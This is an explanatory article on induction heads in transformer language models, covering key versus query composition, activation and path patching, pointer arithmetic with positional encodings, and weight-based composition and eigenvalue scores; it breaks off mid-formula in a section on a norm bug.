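# Key composition and query composition in induction heads: what patching experiments show

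## What an induction head does and which inputs steer it

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys", which the model reads as the pieces "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" turns up again, the head finds the earlier "D", picks out the piece that followed it, and raises the probability of "urs". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described such heads, in models with only two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then argued that they account for most of the improvement in models' predictions as a text gets longer. The evidence was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

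An induction head depends on information from a head in an earlier layer, and that information can reach it through more than one of its inputs.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and these are converted into probabilities. Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with feed-forward (MLP) layers, which work on each position separately. Attention-only transformers omit the MLP layers, which makes them much easier to analyze.

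Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. Each head reads from and writes to a small part of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts and never interact. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For one head, let $x_i$ be the stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at that position or an earlier one.

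1. The head computes a query at the current position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key at every position it may attend to, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The query stands for what position $i$ is looking for, the key for what position $j$ offers for matching.
2. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each pair of positions. (Most implementations also divide it by a constant.)
3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one over $j$. A higher score at one position therefore takes attention away from the others.
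4. The head computes a value at each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

In full, the score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so the query and key weights affect it only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues treat this product as the core of the head's QK circuit. The value and output weights likewise act together as $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the core of the OV circuit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the same convention and gives the usual interpretation that the QK matrix captures where information comes from and the OV matrix captures what information moves. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the residual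 stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so both products are 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64. Some software multiplies vectors from the other side and writes the same products in reverse order.

The QK and OV circuits can be analysed separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run an attention-only model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. If we ignore the normalisation step before each layer, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The QK circuits had already selected the positions to attend to in the first run.

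### Two properties on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means that at the second [A] in [A][B]...[A], the head attends to [B], the token after the earlier [A]. The second is copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

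The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the positions just after its earlier copies, in a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start-of-sequence token. The sequence excludes the most and least common tokens. The copying score also uses 25 random tokens. The head's output is passed directly through the unembedding, the mean logit is subtracted, and negative values are discarded. The score measures how much of the remaining boost goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both scores are averaged over ten examples.

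Random tokens matter because, on real text, a head could look much like an induction head by attending to any earlier token that would plausibly come next, whether or not it had followed the current token before. In a random sequence, the patterns of ordinary language don't help predict the next token.

Copying and prefix-matching scores vary continuously, and a head can score high on one and low on the other. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies text literally and scores 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching. Another head, which attends to matching words across English, French and German, scores 0.20 for copying and 0.85 for prefix matching. Two heads can also both meet the definition even though earlier heads steer them in different ways, so a high score does not show which inputs steer a head.

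### Why one layer is not enough

The residual stream entering the first layer holds only the token at each position and, in some models, a code for the position. A first-layer head's attention score between two positions can therefore depend only on their tokens and positions. Compare the sequences A B C D A and C B A D A. At the final A, an induction head should attend to B in the first sequence and to D in the second. But B, D and the final A are in the same positions in both sequences, so a first-layer head gives B the same score in both, and likewise D. It therefore can't score B higher than D in the first sequence and D higher than B in the second.

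The missing fact is which token came before the candidate. For the head to match on it through the keys, the key at [B] would have to carry the information that [A] precedes it. Olsson and colleagues point out that the identity of [B] is almost irrelevant to where the head should attend. It becomes essential only afterwards, when the OV circuit copies it.

One-layer models learn cruder kinds of copying. Elhage and colleagues describe these models as collections of "skip-trigrams", rules in which an earlier token and the current token together make a third token more likely to come next. One such rule makes "alph" more likely when " Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token is "R". This resembles induction, but the rule is stored in the weights and is specific to the name Ralph, so it would not help the model repeat a pair of random tokens that had appeared next to each other.

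In the induction heads task, a model must output, at every position of an input of length $n$, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can do this only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to $n$.

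The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must learn the bit at that index from a single message. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she must send at least $k$ bits. The proof combines their inputs into one sequence. Alice's bits occupy every second place, and Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the rest. The sequence ends with another question mark, where the correct answer to the induction task is Bob's bit. In a one-layer model, each key and value depends only on its own token and position, so the attention sum splits into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute. For each head, Alice needs to send only her weighted average and her share of the softmax denominator. If a small model could solve the task, this message would be shorter than $k$ bits, which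 is impossible.

A two-layer model avoids this difficulty with a constant number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. The theorem concerns exact solutions on every possible input, which is more than anyone requires of a trained model. Still, Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads form in their ordinary one-layer models, which is consistent with the theorem.

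### Three ways for heads to compose

A second layer helps because its heads read a stream to which the first layer has already written. Take one earlier head and split the stream at each position into two parts: $e$, which comes straight from the token embedding, and $u$, which the earlier head added. The later head's score then expands into four terms:

$$(e_i+u_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j+u_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$$

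A one-layer model has only the term $e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j$. In $e_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$ the earlier head's output enters through the key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. In $u_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j$ it enters through the query: Q-composition. The last term needs both. (Layer normalisation rescales the whole stream before each read, so in a real model a change to one part also slightly changes the weight of the others.)

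The standard account of an induction head is an example of K-composition. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where GPT-2 splits the name into "N" and "athan". A previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it, records at "athan" that the previous token is "N". At the second "N", the induction head's query encodes "N" and matches the key at "athan", which encodes "N" as the previous token. The head then moves the value, which encodes "athan", to the second "N".

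In Q-composition, the output of earlier heads changes a later head's query. For example, GPT-2 small correctly favours "Mary" as the next word after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier heads write a signal about the repeated name into the final position. Later heads that copy names build their queries from this signal, so they attend to Mary more than to John. The signal doesn't change the names' keys. An induction head can also use Q-composition if its query carries the position of the earlier [A] shifted one place forward, which researchers call pointer arithmetic.

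V-composition sends the earlier head's output into the later head's values. If one previous-token head feeds another in this way, the second picks up what the first brought over, so the pair moves information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. V-composition changes what the later head moves but not where it attends. K- and Q-composition change the attention pattern itself, and no single head with a fixed pattern can reproduce that effect.

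The attention pattern of a working induction head shows a strong link from the second [A] to [B], but it doesn't show the previous-token head that the induction head relies on. It is also hard to tell which of the induction head's inputs the previous-token head affects, because its output at a position is available to the queries, keys and values of every later head at that position.

### Activation patching and path patching

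Researchers therefore intervene using activation patching. They replace an activation in one run of a model with its value from a run on another input, then measure how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs. The first uses a clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted input, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted input but restores one activation from the clean run. If this restores the answer "Paris", that activation carried information that matters for the answer. A common measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

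A patching experiment detects only differences between its two inputs, so the choice of the second input determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Using an Italian version of the prompt would instead locate the parts that track the language, and could miss those that process the landmark because they do the same thing on both prompts.

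Some experimenters corrupt the input by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of swapping tokens, and this can change the results a good deal. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers during factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as a swap of similar tokens. In GPT-2 small, noise made one head look harmful to a task that it normally helps with. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text, and recommend token swaps.

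Patching results also depend on the direction of the patch. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. If the behaviour requires both of two components, restoring either one alone does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does not break it. Attention scores tend to be closer to the first case, because a match requires both a suitable query and a suitable key.

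Patching a head's whole output cannot separate the three kinds of composition, because the change spreads to everything downstream. Path patching limits the change to one route. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where they studied the John and Mary task. They choose a sending head and a receiving input, such as a later head's query. They run the model on the original text, but replace the sender's output with its value from a second text and hold every other head at its original output. They record the receiving input's new value, then run the original text again with only that value inserted and let later layers recompute. This excludes every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. They don't hold MLP layers fixed, so a route they treat as direct may still pass through MLPs.

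Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the idea to any set of routes. Take a network with two layer functions $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The input $x$ reaches the output by four routes, and one can give each route its own copy:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test whether the route through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ matters, the experimenter changes $x_3$ alone. The replacement can be another text drawn from the same data, an altered version of the original, an average over the data, or zero. For an induction head, a second text that changes only the first [A] leaves [B] intact, so a patch can detect what the model stored about [B]'s predecessor. An unrelated text changes [B] as well, so a patch to the values will also alter which token the head copies.

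## Two ways to build an induction head, and the patches that tell them apart

An induction head can find [B] through key composition, which relies on a previous-token head, or through query composition, which relies on pointer arithmetic. Both produce the same attention pattern and output, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

### The two routes step by step

In the sequence C A B D E A, with positions numbered 1 to 6, the induction head should attend from position 6 to the B at position 3 to predict what follows the final A. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the query, key and value that each head uses.

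The key route works as in the "Nathan and Mary" example. The previous-token head matches by position, attending to the position one lower and copying the token there, so at position 3 it writes that the previous token was A. At position 6, the induction head's query for A comes straight from the token embedding. This query matches the key at position 3, and the head copies the value there, which carries B.

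In the query route:

1. A duplicate-token head matches tokens. At position 6 it looks for an earlier A, finds one at position 2, and copies its position. The final A now carries the number 2.
2. The induction head turns this 2 into a query for position 3.
3. Every key carries its own position, so the key at position 3 matches. It doesn't need to carry anything about the token before it.
4. The head copies the value at position 3, as before.

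The query route has to add one to a position, and a rotation can do this. Suppose the model represents position $p$ by the pair $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$. Rotating the pair by the angle $\omega$ gives the pair for $p+1$. If the query holds the rotated pair for the earlier copy at $j$, and a key holds the ordinary pair for position $i$, their dot product is

$$\cos(\omega(i-j-1)),$$

which peaks at $i=j+1$. A single pair repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ positions, so the model needs several frequencies to single out one place. The rotation is the same for every $j$, which means that fixed weights can perform it. Elhage and colleagues describe this trick for heads that attend at a fixed distance, provided that the position codes are sinusoidal or become so during training. A previous-token head can use it too, with the rotation reversed.

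Olsson and colleagues report evidence of the query route in GPT-2 and call it a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token, and its OV circuit copies their positional embedding into a subspace of the current position. The induction head then rotates that embedding one token forward. They mention this only briefly and give no measurements, so we can't tell from their report how many of GPT-2's induction heads work this way or how much they rely on it.

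Pointer arithmetic is only one use of Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues note that more sophisticated induction heads shift information into their queries as well as their keys. For example, a query at the final A could also carry E, the token before it, and so favour an earlier A that followed an E. This head would depend on an earlier head through its query without using a pointer, so to establish pointer arithmetic, an experimenter has to show that the earlier head supplies a position.

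### Which positional encodings allow the query route

The duplicate-token head can copy a position only if its values contain one. GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding to each token embedding at the start, so the residual stream contains position information that every query, key and value can depend on.

Unlike GPT-2, the small models that Elhage and colleagues built add sinusoidal position codes to the residual stream's contents just before computing queries and keys, but not values. A head can therefore use position to decide where to attend, but it can't move position from one token to another. A duplicate-token head could find the first A, but the value there would carry only the token A, which the final position already has. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained have the same limitation. Because this design rules out the query route, the route's absence from these models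 is no evidence that GPT-2 lacks it.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the usual choice in open language models today, also leaves the stream alone. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to their positions. If $R(m)$ is the rotation at position $m$, the score between a query at $m$ and a key at $n$ is

$$(R(m)q)^\top R(n)k = q^\top R(n-m)\,k,$$

so the rotations affect the score only through the distance between the two positions. The values stay unrotated, and a duplicate-token head again has no position to copy.

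The key route requires less of the positional encoding because its only positional step is to attend one place back, a fixed distance that RoPE handles easily. The distance from the final A to B varies with the text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) argues that RoPE gives models too little help with variable distances because it favours retrieval at fixed ones. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compares previous-token heads in models with learned positions, with RoPE, and with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The head that the key route needs can therefore form under quite different schemes. In Pythia-410m, which uses RoPE, removing the part of one such head's matching weights that responds to the direction of the offset flattened the head's preference for the previous token and quadrupled the loss on induction.

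### Could a model rebuild the missing positions?

A model without positions in its stream might still work them out and write them there. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found traces of absolute position in the hidden layers of models that had no positional encoding. The paper conjectures that the model can estimate how many tokens came before because causal attention lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, a head could spread its attention evenly. At position $n$ it would give the start token a weight of $1/n$, so the amount of the start token in its output would reveal $n$.

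A count like this quickly loses precision as the position increases. The weight changes from 1/2 to 1/3 between positions 2 and 3, but only from 1/500 to 1/501 between positions 500 and 501. This is a problem for a pointer, which has to distinguish neighbouring positions anywhere in the sequence.

Measurements on rotary models also give little reason to expect precise addresses hundreds of tokens into a text. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much each head's attention depends on absolute position once distance is accounted for. They found such a dependence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and traced it to two sources. One is the causal mask, which makes the softmax sum over more terms at later positions. The other is the residual stream, where the first token, which can attend only to itself, leaves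 a distinctive signal that later heads read. The effect falls about fourfold from the first five positions to the next seven, halves again by position 25, and is small after that. The measure looks for a linear trend and the position profile averages over heads, so a periodic code in a few heads could go undetected.

Some heads seem to specialise in rebuilding position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found them in rotary image models, where most restore either the row or the column of an image patch. But a model can also use rebuilt positions in the key route. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer transformer with no positional encoding in which the first block recovers the positions, and a previous-token head then uses them to prepare the keys for an induction head. Finding position information in the residual stream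 therefore doesn't show which route an induction head takes.

The pointer may not need to be a position embedding. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model labels entities by their order, such as first or second of their type. The model copies the label both to the place that holds the answer and to the place that needs it, and attention matches the two copies. For GPT-2 small, Variengien tentatively suggests that heads in the circuit for the John and Mary task may write the distance back to the earlier name instead of its absolute position. Ji-An and colleagues find the structure of the query route in a standard model of human memory, in which a word retrieves the context where it occurred and that context retrieves the next word.

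### A worked example

Return to C A B D E A and suppose that a match adds 4 to the attention score while everything else adds 0. From position 6 the head can attend to six positions, including its own. Only B matches, so its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+5} \approx 0.92,$$

and each of the others gets less than 0.02. This holds under either route.

For the patches we need a second text. We can use C F B D E A, which replaces only the first A with F. In this text, the previous-token head writes F at position 3 instead of A, and the duplicate-token head at position 6 has no earlier A to point to. We can now run the model on the original text and insert one of these changed signals at a time.

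Replacing the previous-token signal in the keys removes the key route's match, so all six scores are 0 and attention to B drops to 1/6, or about 0.17. The query route doesn't use that signal, so its attention stays at 0.92. Replacing the duplicate-token signal in the query lowers the query route's attention to B and leaves the key route's unchanged.

| Signal replaced | Attention to B, key route | Attention to B, query route |
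| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Previous-token signal in the keys | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Duplicate-token signal in the query | 0.92 | 0.17 |

A drop in attention is fairly weak evidence, because many kinds of damage could cause one. Making the head attend to a different position, chosen in advance, is more convincing. We can take the signals from a donor text, C D B A E A, which swaps the first A with the D. In the donor text, the earlier A is at position 4 and E follows it.

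Under the key route, the donor's previous-token signals mark D as the token before position 3 and A as the token before position 5. When we insert these signals into the keys of the original run, the query for A matches position 5, and attention to E rises to 0.92. Under the query route, we instead insert the donor's duplicate-token signal into the query. That signal points to position 4, so the head attends to the token after it, which is also E. In both cases, the values still come from the original text, and the head copies E instead of B. With either patch, a head that uses only the other route still attends to B.

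The donor test also works better on heads that use both routes. Suppose each route adds 4 on its own, for a total score of 8. Attention to B starts at 0.998, and removing either signal lowers it only to 0.92, so an experimenter could easily conclude that neither signal matters much. If a donor signal is patched into one route instead, B and E both score 4 and each get 0.48 of the attention, which shows the influence of that route. Measuring scores before the softmax also helps, because removing one signal halves the score even when the attention weight hardly changes.

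Researchers have used similar donor tests to study how models retrieve facts such as which object is in which box. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares three explanations: a model could find the answer by the position of its group in the list, by the content of the item that the question asks about, or by a pointer to the answer itself. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same approach, with paired prompts chosen so that each explanation predicts a different outcome. In one example, patching in an activation from the other prompt should yield box B if the model retrieves by position and box C if it retrieves by the word "hat". These patches replace the residual stream, so they show what kind of information the model uses but don't separate keys from queries.

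### Whole inputs and single senders

Replacing an induction head's entire key or query vector is simpler than isolating what one earlier head contributed to it, but this can fail to distinguish the two routes because both need a key and a query. Suppose we take the whole query at position 6 from the text C A B D E D. This query matches a token that follows D under the key route, and the position after the earlier D under the query route. Both are E, so attention moves to E either way.

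Using C F B D E A as the second text fixes part of this. The final token stays the same, so swapping in the whole query from this text has no effect under the key route and breaks the match under the query route. Swapping in the whole key at position 3 breaks the match under the key route and has no effect under the query route. These patches can show which input carries the information, but not which head wrote it.

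To see why, split the stream at position 3 into the part $u$ written by a suspected previous-token head and the part $r$ that came from everywhere else. Ignoring layer normalisation, the score is

$$q^\top W_K(u+r) = q^\top W_K u + q^\top W_K r.$$

Replacing the whole key changes both terms. Suppose the previous-token head supplies 3 of the 4 points and a head that attends more broadly over recent tokens supplies the other 1. The whole-key patch lowers attention to B to 0.17, and would do so however the 4 points were split between the two heads. Replacing $u$ alone leaves a score of 1 and attention of about 0.35, which shows that the previous-token head supplies most of the score but not all of it.

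In deeper models, $r$ may depend on $u$, because heads in between can read the previous-token signal and pass it on. Path patching excludes these indirect routes. If the sender's effect is much smaller than the whole-input effect, other heads, or routes through them, must account for the difference.

*Retrieval and competition* (2026) examines both stages in a rotary model of proteins. Proteins usually start with the amino acid methionine, and one attention head is central to predicting it. Giving this head the complete query from the first position, after rotation, restored 93% of the predictions. Combining the first position's query content with a later position's rotation gave methionine 34% of the time, while combining the later position's content with the first position's rotation gave it only 1% of the time. So the head needed both the right rotation and something that earlier layers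 had put into its query. The researchers had to examine the earlier heads to find that several of them together encode the first position into the query. This signal only distinguishes the first position from later ones, and an induction head's pointer would have to do much more.

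## Reading the route from the weights of a two-layer model

Patching requires running a model on carefully chosen pairs of texts. In a small attention-only model, a researcher can also multiply the weight matrices to see which inputs of a later head an earlier head can affect. Elhage and colleagues did this for a two-layer model and concluded that its induction heads depend on key composition. The model's positional encoding had already ruled out pointer arithmetic, but not all query composition, since a first-layer head could still have added information about tokens to the queries.

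### Expanding the second layer's attention scores

A transformer applies its layers in sequence, so one can write it as a product with one factor per layer. Elhage and colleagues multiply this product out into a sum with one term for each path through the model. They call this path expansion. Applying it to the attention scores of a second-layer head extends the four-term formula for K- and Q-composition to every first-layer head and also keeps track of the positions the information came from.

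Let $t_i$ represent the token at position $i$ as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, so that its embedding is $W_E t_i$. A first-layer head $h$ adds

$$u_i^h = W_{OV}^h \sum_m A^h_{im}\, W_E t_m$$

to the stream at position $i$. Every term in the score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ then has the form

$$\sum_{m,n} (A_q)_{im}\,(A_k)_{jn}\; t_m^\top W\, t_n ,$$

which Elhage and colleagues abbreviate to $A_q\otimes A_k\otimes W$. Here $A_q$ describes how information moved between positions before it entered the query, $A_k$ does the same for the key, and $W$ holds a score for each pair of tokens. Information that stayed at its own position has the identity matrix, Id, in place of an attention pattern.

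| Term | Query carries | Key carries | $W$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\text{Id}\otimes\text{Id}\otimes W$ | its own token | its own token | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ |
| $A^h\otimes\text{Id}\otimes W$ | tokens that head $h$ attended to | its own token | $W_E^\top (W_{OV}^h)^\top W_{QK} W_E$ |
| $\text{Id}\otimes A^h\otimes W$ | its own token | tokens that head $h$ attended to | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E$ |
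| $A^h\otimes A^{h'}\otimes W$ | tokens that head $h$ attended to | tokens that head $h'$ attended to | $W_E^\top (W_{OV}^h)^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h'} W_E$ |

Most of the models in the paper have 12 heads per layer, which gives 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms for each second-layer head.

The term that makes an induction head is $\text{Id}\otimes A^{\text{prev}}\otimes W$, where $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the attention pattern of a previous-token head. If that head attends only to the token just before, the double sum shrinks to a single entry of $W$:

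$$t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}.$$

The score now depends on the current token and on the token before the candidate. In the sequence C A B D E A, the final A's score for position 3 is the entry of $W$ for (A, A), because A comes just before B. Its scores for positions 4 and 5 are the entries for (A, B) and (A, D). If the entries of $W$ are large for equal tokens and small otherwise, the head attends to B.

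This is the minimal version. Elhage and colleagues report that some other two-layer models also develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back, presumably to create a term like the one in the last row of the table. In that term, the query carries the token one place back and the key carries the token two places back.

Elhage and colleagues fold most of the layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one scaling factor for each position. That factor varies with the text, so the weights determine the form of each term but not its exact size.

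The Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which the paper appeared, includes companion exercises on building induction heads by hand. A small example could use a stream of 16 dimensions and heads of 4, with dimensions 0 to 3 of the stream holding the current token's identity. A previous-token head copies the preceding token's identity into dimensions 8 to 11. The induction head reads its queries from dimensions 0 to 3 and its keys from dimensions 8 to 11. The product $W_{QK}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is then the identity matrix on dimensions 0 to 3 and zero elsewhere, so the head directly compares the current token with the token before each candidate.

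### A score for each pair of heads

In a trained model nobody knows beforehand which dimensions hold what. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each $W$ in the table also has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore begin with a summary that leaves out the embeddings and gives a single number for each pair of heads and each kind of composition. If head 1 is in the first layer and head 2 in the second, the three composition scores are

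$$C_Q=\frac{\lVert (W_{QK}^{2})^\top W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F},\qquad
C_K=\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F},\qquad
C_V=\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. All three scores lie between 0 and 1. In the hand-built example, each matrix contains four ones, so its norm is 2. The product for the keys also has norm 2, which gives $C_K = 2/(2\times 2) = 0.5$. The product for the queries is zero because the previous-token head writes to dimensions that the queries don't read.

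The simplest case has heads of rank one, which read and write along one direction each. Let the first-layer head read along a unit vector $r$ and write along $w$, so that $W_{OV}^1 = a\,w r^\top$. Let the second-layer head use direction $q$ for its queries and $k$ for its keys, so that $W_{QK}^2 = b\,q k^\top$. Then

$$W_{QK}^2W_{OV}^1 = ab\,(k\cdot w)\,q r^\top .$$

For positive $a$ and $b$, the norm of this product is $ab\,|k\cdot w|$. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices, $a$ and $b$, leaves

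$$C_K = |k\cdot w| ,$$

the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction that the earlier head writes and the direction that the later head's keys read. In the same way, $C_Q=|q\cdot w|$. If $k$ and $q$ are perpendicular and $w=0.8k+0.6q$, the K score is 0.8 and the Q score is 0.6.

The strengths $a$ and $b$ cancel, so a high score doesn't mean that the pair has much effect on attention. The score doesn't depend on sign either. If we reverse $w$, the K score is still 0.8, but tokens that used to attract the head's attention now repel it.

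Real heads have many directions. The forum post *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* and the appendix by Yamagiwa and colleagues both write the general score as a weighted sum of squared cosines:

$$C_K^2=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i'^{\,2}\,\sigma_j^2\cos^2\theta_{ij}}{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i'^{\,2}\right)\left(\sum_j\sigma_j^2\right)} .$$

The singular values $\sigma_j$ of the earlier head's OV matrix give the strength of each direction the head writes. The $\sigma_i'$ give the strength of each direction the later head's keys read, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between written direction $j$ and read direction $i$.

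This formula also gives the score expected by chance. In a stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two unrelated directions averages $1/d$, so two matrices with unrelated orientations should score about $1/\sqrt d$, whatever their rank. For $d=768$, that is 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimate this baseline by averaging the scores of random matrices of the same shapes, then subtract it, so a positive result means more composition than expected by chance.

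Few real pairs of heads could score near the upper limit of 1. If two heads share all 64 of their directions and use them equally, the score is only $8/(8\times8)=0.125$. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator, which multiplies the two heads' singular values pairwise before taking the norm. This raises the score in the example to 1. With this denominator, the score reaches its maximum when both heads use the same directions in the same order of strength.

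In the figure that Elhage and colleagues originally published, only K-composition stood out, and it linked a single first-layer head to some of the second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. On random tokens repeated three times, the second-layer heads showed the induction pattern, and they attended to the start token when the current token had no earlier copy. The composition scores identified the linked pairs, but attention patterns were also needed to recognise the previous-token head.

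### Matching, copying and eigenvalues

A high K score doesn't distinguish a head that gives high scores to equal tokens from one that gives them low scores or pairs each token with an unrelated one. In an induction head, the $W$ in the $\text{Id}\otimes A^{\text{prev}}\otimes W$ term must give high scores to equal tokens, and the OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ with $W_U$ the unembedding, must raise the logit of the token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call such an OV circuit a copying matrix, and the corresponding $W$ is a matching matrix. Both relate each token to itself, so the same test can work for both.

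The test uses eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv=\lambda v$. When $M$ is an OV circuit and $\lambda$ is positive, some weighted mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture might have positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. Attending to a plural word would then make plurals more likely and singulars less likely. A random matrix has positive and negative eigenvalues in equal numbers, and many complex ones, while a copying matrix should have mostly positive ones. One can summarise this with the ratio

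$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive or zero (and at least one is positive), and near 0 for a typical random matrix.

The calculation takes little compute even though the matrices are huge, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Reordering the factors replaces a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix with a 64-by-64 one. In a one-layer model, the test classified 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the weights. In the two-layer model, they plotted each head by how positive its matching and copying eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads fell in the corner where both are strongly positive.

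This might look circular. Elhage and colleagues had singled out these heads for their K-composition, and the matching test uses the same product of weights. They reply that a large product has no reason to be a positive one. The rank-one example supports them. The only non-zero eigenvalue of its product is

$$ab\,(k\cdot w)(r\cdot q),$$

and reversing $w$ changes its sign without changing the K score. The induction head's own OV matrix doesn't enter the K score at all, so its positive eigenvalues are separate evidence.

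The test has weaknesses, and Elhage and colleagues warn that it can't prove a matrix copies in every sense one might mean. Eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other, which allows odd cases. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\-3&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

where each column shows how attending to one token changes the two logits. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive. Yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 2 and raises the other's by 5. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so if they are all positive, the matrix copies on average, but individual tokens can be exceptions.

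In practice, such exceptions don't seem to have made the test unreliable. When Olsson and colleagues later measured copying and prefix matching from the behaviour of heads in small attention-only models, the scores correlated well with the corresponding eigenvalue measures. This supports the test because the behavioural scores don't assume which earlier head is involved. But the matching term can have positive eigenvalues and still be too small to outweigh the other 168 terms in the score.

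### The wrong norm and the corrected figure

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later reported a bug that affected the figure of composition scores. The team had written a library for handling low-rank matrices efficiently, and it applied the reordering trick for eigenvalues to the Frobenius norm as well. Reordering can change that norm. For K-composition, the library should have computed

$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V\rVert_F ,$$

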